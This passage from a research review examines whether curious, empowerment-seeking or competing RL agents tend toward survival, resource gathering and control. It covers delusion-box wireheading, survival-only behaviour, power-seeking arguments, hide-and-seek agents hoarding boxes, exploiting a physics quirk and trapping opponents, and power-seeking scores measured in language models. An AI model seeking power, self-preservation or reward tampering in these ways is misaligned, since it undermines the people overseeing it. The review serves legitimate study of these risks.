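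They also removed the signal that tells a learning algorithm when an episode has ended, because it can reveal what the designers want. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. If the rewards were negative, the agent would try to end the game as quickly as possible. Burda and colleagues write that without the signal, "death is just another transition to the agent", which it should avoid only if death is boring.

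The agents avoided dying anyway, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball knocks more of them out. Losing the last life restores the original wall, so an agent has to stay alive to keep seeing unfamiliar patterns.

This is good evidence for survival as a means, because the researchers had removed the obvious ways training could reward it directly. But they based the explanation on observing the games and did not test it by changing what happened after death. A simple test would be to make death lead somewhere new. Suppose that continuing the current game is worth 10 to the agent and a familiar beginning is worth 2. With γ at 0.9, dying is worth 1.8, so the agent avoids it. If dying instead opened an unseen level worth 20, it would be worth 18, and the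 agent should die deliberately.

A robot would have a similar incentive to let its battery die if someone then carried it to an unfamiliar floor and recharged it. If nobody came, the robot would earn no more curiosity reward, which is worse than even the most boring restart. The same curiosity reward can therefore make an agent avoid death or seek it, depending on what follows. Burda and colleagues' agents learned to stay alive in their games because dying sent them back to a familiar beginning.

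Curiosity often happened to match what the game designers rewarded. Agents whose features came from a network trained to work out which action had just been taken scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, compared with 70 per cent for agents using features from an untrained, random network. Measured over most of the training period, the figures were about 71 and 67 per cent. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play, either because exploring had little to do with scoring or because they explored inefficiently. Burda and colleagues suggest that the match is often good because game designers place new things along the route they want players to take, which would mean the high scores are due as much to the games' design as to curiosity.

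In Pong, an agent can prolong play without winning. The curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces rather than points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator. Beating an opponent ends a rally, so curiosity in this game rewarded the agent for continuing to play but not for dominating. In Super Mario Bros., by contrast, progress requires getting past enemies, and an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels and defeated bosses.

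### The noisy television

Prediction error has a well-known flaw as a reward. If what happens next is truly random, even a perfect model can't predict it, and the reward never fades. A television in the robot's new room that shows one of eight channels at random would earn it 3 bits on every step. With γ at 0.9, that is worth 30 bits, compared with about 19.5 for opening ten unexplored rooms one after another, so the robot would do best to stay and watch.

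Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment into a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

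The television also gives the agent watching it a permanent reason to keep its battery charged. A badly designed curiosity reward could produce a more persistent interest in energy than a well-designed one. That interest would be narrow, because the agent would need only enough power to keep watching and would have little use for tools, space or control over others.

In theory, rewarding information gain solves the problem, because an agent has nothing more to learn from the channels once it knows they are random. Aslanides and colleagues tested this in a maze where one tile gave a reward at random, three times in four. In one version, the agents knew the layout and had to find only the tile. Two agents that sought improbable observations found it and stayed there, because it was the only remaining source of surprise. The agent that sought information had no such reason to stay. When the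 agents also had to learn the layout, the information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the other two, and in one run it discovered over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

These agents explicitly tracked their uncertainty about a small, simple world. Agents that learn from images can only estimate what they have learned, and they may be unable to distinguish what they haven't yet learned from what is random.

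### Lava and ice

Mantiuk and colleagues tested curious agents in a grid world where exploring could be dangerous. The agents could step forward or turn left or right. Ice made the result of a step unpredictable, and lava killed the agent and ended the episode. Each agent started in a corner that it could leave only through a narrow gap between walls and lava. It could then reach a larger area by a shortcut over the ice or by a longer but more reliable route.

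Mantiuk and colleagues compared novelty, information gain and empowerment, which measures an agent's control over what it later observes. They also tested the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. One set of agents received their exact position and direction and learned by counting what followed each action. The researchers ran each of these agents five times for 10,000 steps.

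Among these agents, the one seeking information discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict it and slipped into the lava. The agent seeking empowerment never died, because it stayed where it started. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided places it couldn't control once it recognised them. It had a better ratio of states discovered to deaths than agents with either reward alone.

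This is consistent with Burda and colleagues' finding that curious agents avoid death, because curiosity favors survival only when surviving leads to more discoveries than taking risks does. In both studies, an agent that died lost only what it could have learned before the next restart. In Breakout, the interesting patterns appeared only if the agent stayed alive. On the grid, some of the most interesting squares were next to the lava, so the agent could get more reward by taking risks.

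The combined agent's caution doesn't support instrumental convergence either. Mantiuk and colleagues rewarded it directly for control, so its avoidance of ice is at least partly a direct result of that reward. The agent rewarded only for information gain is the relevant comparison, and it did not become careful in order to learn more.

A second set of agents used DreamerV3, a system that learns its own compressed description of the world from images. After a million steps, the agent seeking empowerment had explored its whole starting corner but still hadn't passed through the gap. Combining the rewards helped these agents less than it had helped the first set.

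Mantiuk and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 agents in four simpler kinds of grid, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. They then tested the agents in new grids with a reward for reaching a goal. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable worlds, and empowerment worked best in random ones. Combined rewards generally worked at least as well as either reward alone.

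In a harmless world with randomly moving walls, the information-seeking agent watched the walls and rarely reached the goal, much like an agent in front of a noisy television. The novelty-seeking agent earned reward even more easily, because its description of the world kept changing as it learned, so places it had already visited counted as new. It saw less variety than any of the other agents. A continually learning agent that never stops revising its description may never run out of novelty, even in a building it knows well. That novelty would keep giving it a reason to stay charged, without leading it to explore or gather anything else.

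### Agents that seek only knowledge

The theory of ideal agents removes these practical failures by assuming unlimited computing power. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world optimally, without a teacher. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) then asked what such an agent would do if it could deceive itself, and if its world could destroy it.

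Their agent begins with a list of every computer program that might describe its world, each with a weight for how plausible it is. Every observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else. The agent's utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is everything it has done and observed, and ρ(h) is the total initial weight of the programs that still fit. The agent tries to make this total as small as possible at a fixed time in the future. With eight equally plausible worlds, one observation that leaves a single candidate reduces ρ from 1 to 1/8.

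Ring and Orseau give their agents access to a "delusion box", which lets them rewrite their own observations. An agent that seeks reward can program the box to show it the maximum reward. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that seeks correct predictions can program the box to show it something predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge gains little from either trick. If it programs the box to show a cat and then sees a cat, it learns nothing about the outside world. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not consistently use the box.

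Ring and Orseau then allow the world to overwrite the agent's code, which amounts to killing it. The reward-seeker with a delusion box is guaranteed maximum reward as long as its code remains intact, so under the conditions they describe, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because a damaged agent can no longer choose informative actions. But it still has to explore to learn anything, and they say only that the threat of death makes it more timid.

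The knowledge-seeker would defeat its purpose by avoiding every risk. It treats survival as a means to knowledge and would in principle give up survival for a sufficiently informative observation. A pure survival agent, by contrast, will in some worlds permanently stop exploring once it believes that a certain action might damage its code.

Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that their arguments about the delusion box are not complete proofs, and that the knowledge-seeker relies on a very specialised utility function and way of weighting time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the knowledge-seeker may prefer the real world if the box can't generate random observations. A box that could generate them would act like a noisy television that was always available to the agent.

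*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that seeks information gain and avoids this weakness because it doesn't treat noise as information. The paper also shows that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that curiosity makes survival worthwhile, at least while there is something left to learn. Mantiuk and colleagues' agents fell far short of this ideal, and their lava was not an inescapable trap, since a new episode always followed.

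### From knowledge to control

Survival is only one of the proposed instrumental goals. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) argues more broadly that curiosity creates pressure for an agent to expand its abilities. An agent rewarded for learning progress, meaning improvement in its ability to predict or compress what it observes, soon stops earning reward from random or trivial patterns. To keep improving, it may need to see more, do more or delegate more. The argument is plausible, but it requires a world where greater ability lets the agent discover more. Mantiuk and colleagues' grid had no tools to pick up and no helpers to direct, so the information-seeker's lack of interest in control there is weak evidence against the argument.

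*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that the drive to reduce uncertainty can lead to power-seeking, even in an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity. However, the argument depends on interpreting part of the agent's objective as a form of empowerment, so the objective rewards control directly.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both curiosity and power-seeking in 13 language models, rather than in robots. It scored curiosity by how often a model asked for missing information and how often it chose to explore even when that reduced safety. It scored power-seeking by how often a model chose power when it had no task, and by how readily its plans for a task included gathering resources or increasing its own power.

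Curiosity scores were generally low. Power-seeking scores were intermediate and varied considerably between models, so power-seeking did not require much curiosity of the kind Huang and colleagues measured. They don't report whether the more curious models also scored higher on power-seeking. With 13 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. They average both scores with three others into a single measure of motive, and each of their 20 risk scenarios involves only one motive, so the scenarios can't show how curiosity and power-seeking interact.

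Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. A language model may ask a clarifying question because its training rewarded helpful answers, which has little to do with a reward for prediction error or information gain. A more direct experiment would train otherwise identical agents with different amounts of curiosity reward in a world with tools and energy, and measure how much of each they gathered.

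## How exploration and competition reveal useful objects

An agent must find tools and learn what they do before it can gather them. The theorems about optimal agents do not cover this step, because an optimal agent already knows where everything is. A robot that learns from experience may never discover what a useful object is for, even if the object is always nearby.

### A key that the agent never reaches

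Turner and Tadepalli treat training as a function. Its input θ is whatever the designers set, such as the reward for each outcome, and its output is the probability that the trained agent ends up in one set of outcomes or another. Call the smaller set A and the larger one B. Training is retargetable from A to B if a single swap φ of the rewards turns every case that favours A into one that favours B:

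if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

Whenever this condition holds, at least as many permutations of any reward favour B as favour A. The condition is looser than its name suggests, since even a process that picks a final outcome at random meets it. Such a process never favours the smaller set, so there is nothing to swap. A process that always leads to A, whatever the reward, does not meet the condition.

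Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player starts on a platform with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down at once. If changing the reward can only change which first action the player learns, most rewards favour one of the other four, and the player dies. If changing the reward can change which final outcome the player learns to reach, most rewards favour the ladder, because nearly everything the player could do later requires surviving. So retargetability leads to survival only if it applies to distant outcomes.

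The first room contains a key that the player needs to open a door and leave. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that designers reward only the items the player holds at the end, with a separate value for each kind. They then compare three algorithms.

The first is DQN, an early method for learning Atari games from the screen. In published tests it scored zero, so it never reached the key. It would have received no reward whatever the items' values, so changing those values could not have led it to leave the room.

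The second is an imaginary algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If the trained agent stays in the first room with its key, the key must be worth more than the sword. If the two values are swapped, the agent leaves to fetch the sword. However, Turner and Tadepalli's list of reachable outcomes includes finishing with both items, which is worth more than the key alone whenever both have positive value. A perfect optimiser would therefore leave under either set of values. The swap changes whether the agent leaves only if the algorithm has learned to fetch one item or the other but not both.

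The third, Go-Explore, can explore the whole level. It can reach more combinations of items, so designers should be able to redirect it in more ways.

Turner and Tadepalli prove parts of this argument. One proof covers an agent that perfectly maximises the value of its final items. Under at least three times as many permutations of the four values, it leaves the first room instead of staying, because that room offers only a key and the rest of the level offers a sword, a torch or an amulet. Another proof covers a simple learner that has T attempts at choosing among five actions and explores with probability ε on each attempt. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most

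(1 − ε/4)^T

With ε at 0.1, this limit is about 78 per cent after ten attempts and 8 per cent after a hundred. Long sequences are far harder to find. If only one sequence of 20 actions led to the key, random play would have one chance in about 95 trillion of finding it.

The comparison of the three algorithms is less rigorous. Turner and Tadepalli deduce their point about DQN from its published score, and they judge that Go-Explore is "probably good at exploring". They didn't retrain either algorithm with different item values. That would be a fair test, since four values have only 24 permutations and an experimenter could count how many of them lead each algorithm to leave the room.

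They label their broader claims as speculation: that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, that trained agents may acquire internal goals that depend on the reward, and that advanced training would then mostly produce agents that seek power. In 2022, they attributed the absence of danger to the fact that agents at the time couldn't learn such long sequences of actions. If they are right, an agent that doesn't seek resources may simply be bad at exploring.

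### Returning before exploring

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) traces the failures of earlier algorithms to two problems. An algorithm may lose track of promising places it has visited, or its exploratory actions may divert it on the way back to them. The paper's algorithm, Go-Explore, avoids both by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar ones into cells. It picks a cell, returns there, explores by acting randomly, and adds any new cells to the archive. In the main experiments, it returned by restoring a saved state of the simulator. A second training phase then used the best routes as demonstrations to produce a policy that could cope with random disturbances.

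On Montezuma's Revenge, this policy averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human player. The earlier paper *Go-Explore* (2019) reports almost the same average. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined the cells by the player's room, position, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

The game awards points for picking up a key, and the higher-scoring version of Go-Explore also counted keys when deciding whether a situation was new. Go-Explore therefore had a direct incentive to collect keys as well as a practical use for them. Its success does little to show that agents seek keys as a means to other goals, though it is good evidence that discovery was the obstacle.

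A robot task supports the same conclusion. Ecoffet and colleagues simulated an arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. It earned a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, never found the reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based curiosity reward did no better, even though it used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as much experience. It earned curiosity rewards for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, so it could not reach most of the cells. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on all four shelves, and the policies trained on these solutions succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

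A physical robot can't restore a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of Go-Explore that uses a learned policy to return to earlier states, which can make exploration more efficient. That version would suit a robot better, but only when the earlier state can still be reached. A robot that drops and breaks a cup, for example, has to continue exploring with the cup broken.

### Boxes that earned nothing

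Competition can lead agents to objects that they would otherwise ignore. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders earned one point if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. Agents that strayed too far outside the play area lost 10 points. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and neither team earned points.

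The world contained three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. No reward depended on touching, moving or holding any of these things. The agents nevertheless went through six stages:

| Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
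| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| Later | Hiders lock every unused box before building |

The ride was possible because of a quirk in the simulation, which let an agent push itself along while holding the box underneath it.

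By the last stage, hiders were locking up objects they had no use for themselves, which resembles hoarding. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Hiders began locking ramps away only after seekers had learned to climb them, and spare boxes only after seekers had learned to ride them. This timing is good evidence that hiders locked the objects to keep them from the seekers and so stay hidden. A stricter test would be to make the ramps too slippery to climb, continue training, and see whether the hiders stop locking them.

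Shortening the horizon would be less informative in this game. Baker and colleagues set γ at 0.998, so at the start of an episode a reward 96 steps away kept about 83 per cent of its value, compared with about 0.004 per cent if γ were 0.9. But the agents can earn no other reward during the preparation phase, so even a short-sighted hider would do best to build a fort, although it would have a much weaker signal to learn from.

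The two teams had exactly opposite goals, yet both came to seek control of the same ramps and boxes, which is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. This complicates Tarsney's expectation that convergence will be of little use for predicting behaviour in a world of many competing agents. Here the objects were valuable because of the competition, since locking a ramp away helps a team only if its opponents might otherwise use it.

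Baker and colleagues also changed the goals. In one version, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food in the middle of the play area while out of sight, and they moved their forts to surround it. In another, each piece of food disappeared when eaten and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. Hiders built a fort around the square when its sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, but when they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The larger square apparently took too much effort to defend, or defending it was too hard to learn.

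The third version removed the reward for hiding. Seekers earned a reward of 3 for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. During the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes, although Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. No reward depended directly on the seekers' freedom of movement, but trapping them was an effective way to protect the food. This is the clearest case in these experiments of agents taking control of other agents as a means to another goal.

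The range of goals was still narrow, since each gave hiders a reason to keep seekers away from something. The designers had also supplied lockable boxes and little else to use. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and reduced each team to one agent, only two of the six stages appeared, and hiders carried boxes as shields. Agents trained with much smaller batches of experience never reached ramp defence. An agent may not discover what a useful object is for if its world has too little variety or its training provides too little data.

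### The same boxes under a curiosity reward

Baker and colleagues placed agents with a curiosity reward in the same kind of world. The agents earned 0.1/√N for reaching a state they had visited N times before. They started in one quarter of the play area so that they always had somewhere new to go.

The agents' behavior depended on how a state was defined. When the state included only the boxes' positions, a single agent moved around widely and pushed the boxes a long way. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, the agent moved them less. It also moved them little when the state included everything that agents in the full game could observe. In this last case, a method that rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network did slightly better than counting visits to states.

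Baker and colleagues conclude that in a complex world, curiosity requires people to pick out the interesting features by hand, while competition does not. If a state consists only of box positions, the agent can reach a new state only by moving a box, so the curiosity reward directly rewards moving boxes. Hiders were not directly rewarded for moving boxes, but they also had more use for them than a curious agent did, since a curious agent had nobody to hide from and so no need for a fort. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that curious agents would ignore tools that helped them make discoveries.

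Baker and colleagues used five further tests to measure whether skills from hide-and-seek carried over to other tasks. They reset the last layers of the trained networks, then trained the networks further on each task. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch and agents trained first on curiosity at locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the curious agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind each wall.

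The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes, yet they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and ended at the same level. On the tasks that involved arranging boxes, agents taken from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as those from later stages. The agents' skill at building shelters seems to have been closely tied to the game in which they learned it. These tests measured skill under new rewards, so they can't show whether the agents had come to value boxes for their own sake.

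### Robot skills that came and went

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained two simulated robots, a JACO arm with two cubes in front of it and a small humanoid called OP3, for 100,000 episodes each. Each robot's only reward was a curiosity reward, a scaled version of its prediction error.

The arm first pushed both cubes around and soon found that the sloping sides of the bin made the cubes easier to pick up. After about 15,000 episodes it was concentrating on the red cube and lifting it. After 25,000 it could reliably pick up an object without using the slopes, and after 40,000 it was carrying cubes out of its normal workspace. Later it balanced them on their edges and corners, and after about 80,000 episodes it began moving both at once.

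The humanoid spent its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. It then learned to shuffle back and forth, swing its arms to take larger steps, stand on one foot and catch itself when it fell backwards, which led it to discover sitting down. After about 55,000 episodes it returned to walking, now with quick turns and safe backward leaps. The timeline for each robot describes a single run, but Groth and colleagues report that varied and recognisable behaviours appeared consistently.

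Balancing helped the humanoid earn reward indirectly, while lifting the cube earned the arm reward more directly. An episode ended early if the humanoid leaned more than 15 degrees from upright at the hip. Its curiosity reward could never be negative, so staying upright gave it more steps on which to earn reward. Staying alive in Breakout helped in a similar way, except that a player who died continued from a familiar start, while a fall ended the humanoid's reward. Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting the cube gave the arm a new quantity to mispredict, the cube's height.

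The arm's focus on the red cube was also temporary. DeepMind's *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, a short account of the same study, explains that once the reward for a behaviour fades, the robot switches to one that earns more, and the new behaviour overwrites the old. A curious continual learner might likewise learn to collect something well, then lose both the habit and the skill.

To preserve the skills, Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They then gave five randomly chosen copies to a new agent that had to learn to lift the red cube. Copies from the first 10,000 episodes helped less than those from the next 20,000, which sped up learning about as much as a series of rewards designed by hand. The curious arm had no later task for which lifting was useful. The skills became means to a goal because the researchers stored them and gave the new agent a goal.

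In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) rewarded a simulated robot, which resembled a small truck crane, for carrying out commands it heard, such as "push red cube". It also earned intrinsic rewards for unpredictable sensations and varied movements. It trained on 60 of 180 possible commands. When its curiosity covered all its senses, including what it heard from a voice that named each thing it had just achieved, it succeeded on about 85 per cent of the commands it had never practised. Robots with less curiosity did worse.

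The robots learned to watch an object first, then to approach it, then to touch its top, and only much later to push it. In the middle of training they seemed to be playing. Watching and approaching were easier than pushing and were rewarded as separate commands, so the robots would probably have learned them early anyway. The robots could also have learned them as a means to pushing, since a robot must get near an object before it can push it. Tinker and colleagues could test between these explanations by training a robot on pushing commands alone and checking whether it still learned to watch and approach first.

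### Gathering in Minecraft-like worlds

Minecraft and simpler games like it seem well suited to studying resource-seeking, because players collect wood and stone, make tools from them, and use the tools to reach rarer materials. Whether an agent's gathering in these games counts as evidence of resource-seeking depends on who or what set the goal.

Crafter is a simplified 2D version of Minecraft that many researchers use. According to *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), its standard reward comes mainly from 22 achievements, ranging from making basic tools to finding diamonds. An agent that gathers resources under this reward is therefore largely doing what it was rewarded for.

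Other studies give agents written instructions to gather things. *EviCraft* (2026) tells Minecraft agents either to progress towards a distant portal, which requires increasingly rare materials, or to obtain as many types of item as possible. *VoyagerVision* (2025) tests a language-model agent on gathering resources and on building, and reports an average of 2.75 different completed buildings per run. The language-model agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) share a world, and the default prompt gives them "no set goal" but suggests that they might explore, survive, cooperate, compete or fight. An agent that tries to survive may be following that suggestion, so the version with no motivational prompt is the better test, although the model has still learned about survival from human writing.

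Agents with only a curiosity reward provide cleaner evidence. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared adults, children and trained agents in Crafter. The people played for up to 20 minutes without being told the aim or shown a score. Some agents were rewarded for the variety of states they visited or for information gain, and others received a reward tailored to the game. The curious agents gathered some resources and unlocked some achievements, but the agents with the tailored reward gathered more and beat them on most measures of exploration. Adults beat the curious agents on every measure.

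Lidayan and colleagues also found that empowerment, the measure of control described earlier, rose steadily throughout training. The agents rewarded for information gain ended up with about as much as those with the tailored reward. The rise is weak evidence that the agents were seeking control, because an agent could raise its total just by trying more things in more places. The researchers summed empowerment over all the situations an agent had met, and they treated any untried action as having unpredictable results.

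Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, used a newer curiosity reward in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. With no reward for the task, their agent unlocked more achievements than agents using three earlier curiosity methods. If the agent's learned model is perfect, its expected reward is

r = H(future | state, action) + E[log p(future)]

The first term is large when many different futures could follow from an action. The second is large when those futures consist of states the agent has often visited. So the agent seeks familiar situations that could lead in many directions. Having a pickaxe might be one such situation, because the agent can go mining or carry on as before. Nobody told the agent to make tools, so it discovered gathering for itself. But the result depends more on the designers' choices than it first appears, because a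 reward for having many possible futures is close to a reward for keeping options open.

| Study | What set the goal | Was gathering rewarded, prompted or discovered? |
|---|---|---|
| *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* | Points for achievements | Rewarded |
| *EviCraft* | Instructions to progress or collect items | Prompted |
| *VoyagerVision* | Gathering and building tasks | Prompted |
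| *TerraLingua* | A prompt that suggests possible aims | Survival suggested in the default version |
| Lidayan and colleagues, curious agents | Variety or information gain | Discovered, but limited |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Many possible futures | Discovered, under a reward close to open options |

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that in curiosity research generally, an engineered signal such as novelty or prediction error still defines progress, even when there is no fixed task. The study instead examines what an already capable agent does without a reward or curriculum to define which activities are worthwhile. It finds that the agent's activity can resemble play and produce knowledge the agent can reuse.

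None of these studies varied how useful the materials were while keeping the curiosity reward the same. An experimenter could do this in Crafter by making half the tools have no effect. If curious agents collected wood because tools opened up new places, they should eventually collect less of it in the worlds where tools did nothing. If they collected it because a changing inventory was itself novel, they should collect about as much in both.

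### A purpose spoken aloud

Engineers who want useful robots often regard unfocused curiosity as a waste of time. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) let a user focus a simulated robot arm's curiosity on particular objects. The arm sat on a table with three coloured cubes and two boxes. The user gave an instruction such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", and a language model chose the relevant objects from a list of those the camera could see.

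The system then trained the robot with its arm starting near a relevant object, and added two rewards to the usual one for novelty. The arm earned one for being within 15 centimetres of the object and the other for lifting it at least 5 centimetres. All three rewards had equal weight.

Cartoni and colleagues tested the arm on 24 goals. It did much better than two unfocused systems at tasks with the chosen cube, but somewhat worse with the other objects. It also learned to pick the cube up and place it in a box, which the other systems had not begun to learn. There were only three training runs for each purpose, and the results don't separate the effects of the starting position and the rewards, because both changed together.

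The robot approached and lifted blue cubes because it earned rewards for doing so, though an observer who saw only the finished behaviour might conclude that it had grown fond of them. It earned no separate reward for pushing the cube or putting it in a box, but learned to do both through the extra practice. A small change to the design determined which object the robot sought and what it learned to do with it.

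The robot is also retargetable in the everyday sense, since a user can redirect it from blue cubes to green ones with a sentence. This doesn't make it likely to seek power, because Turner and Tadepalli's argument requires one set of outcomes to be larger than the other, and a blue cube gives the arm no more options than a green one. That would change if one of the cubes were replaced with a battery or a key to the next room.

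## When control itself is the reward

An engineer who can't predict whether a battery, a key or a blue cube will prove useful can reward a robot for control in general. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control that works for any body with sensors, so that nobody would have to design a new utility function for every case. It treats a robot's actions as messages that arrive in its later observations. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information those messages could carry:

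E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

Here s is the robot's situation, A is its action and S′ is what it observes next. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions in s. H(S′ | s) is the uncertainty about the next observation when the action is unknown, and H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is high where the robot's actions can lead to many different observations and each action has a predictable result.

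### Five squares, three squares, none

Suppose a robot on a grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put, and only walls can stop it. In the open it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Beside a wall it can reach four squares (2 bits), and in a corner three (about 1.58 bits). Once switched off, it has only one possible next observation, so its empowerment is 0. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

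Counting squares measures empowerment only when the outcome of each action is certain. If the floor is so slippery that every action sends the robot to one of the five squares at random, its actions carry no information and its empowerment is 0. A television that changes channel at random also adds no empowerment, though it can hold the attention of an agent that seeks prediction error forever. If the robot can see the screen and choose among eight channels with a remote control, the television gives it 3 bits of empowerment. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the measure as counting the options "available and visible" to an organism.

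Empowerment also depends on the horizon, the number of steps the robot looks ahead. With a two-step horizon in the open, the robot has 25 sequences of actions but can reach only 13 squares, which gives 3.70 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives a case where a short horizon misses control entirely. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, then observes whether its two choices differed. Its empowerment is 0 with a one-step horizon, because the first choice has no visible effect, but 1 bit with a two-step horizon. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead will likewise assign no value to a key to a distant door.

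An agent can have plenty of empowerment while doing nothing, because empowerment measures what it could do. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this potential empowerment and distinguishes it from effective empowerment, the influence that a policy actually exerts. A hiker who stays on a peak with a choice of trails has potential empowerment, while hikers who set off down different trails show effective empowerment. Many methods for learning skills maximise effective empowerment, but Ji and colleagues know of none that maximises potential empowerment at scale in continuous, high-dimensional worlds. The evidence about agents that seek out positions of control therefore comes mostly from small grid worlds.

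Salge and colleagues add that empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore. An agent that has plenty of control where it is has no incentive to leave, even if it knows little about its world. This helps explain why the empowerment-seeker on the lava-and-ice grid never left its starting corner.

### A reward that gives the answer away

Ji and colleagues built a grid in which an agent starts at the bottom of a hallway with a key at the top. Without the key, it can't enter some parts of the grid. An agent whose only reward was potential empowerment picked up the key and carried it to the middle of the room, the position from which it could do the most.

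In one respect this is resource-seeking, because the agent got no reward for the key itself and sought it as a means to control. But the designers had made control the goal, so the result is not evidence of convergence.

A proper test would be to train agents for something else and then measure their empowerment. Salge and colleagues propose evolving agents under other objectives and checking how their empowerment changes. One of their hypotheses is that natural selection, which favours reproduction, has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. That would be convergence across living things, but they say that the work so far doesn't settle it.

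The other useful evidence would be a reward that leads agents to control their world even though it has no term for control. Rewards for predictability are the obvious candidates, because an agent can make its world more predictable by controlling it.

### Hide, watch or stop

SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), a method by Berseth and colleagues, rewards an agent when its current state resembles those it has already visited. In a world that keeps changing by itself, the agent has to intervene to keep things familiar. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent that sees only part of its world can instead avoid surprise by going somewhere little happens.

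The test world has an empty room on the left, called the "dark room", and a room on the right with moving particles. The agent can permanently stop a particle by tagging it. In the larger version, the agent sees a 5-by-5 patch of a 15-by-15 world with five particles, and each episode lasts 100 steps.

Rhinehart and colleagues compared several intrinsic rewards. The SMiRL agent, which they rewarded for predictable views, often hid in the dark room and left the particles moving. An agent rewarded for information about the locations of things found the particles and watched them, but didn't stop them. An agent trained with their method, IC2, sought out the particles and stopped them.

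IC2 depends on a learned model that maintains a belief about the whole world, including the parts out of view. Its reward is

r = −KL( current belief ‖ average belief so far in the episode )

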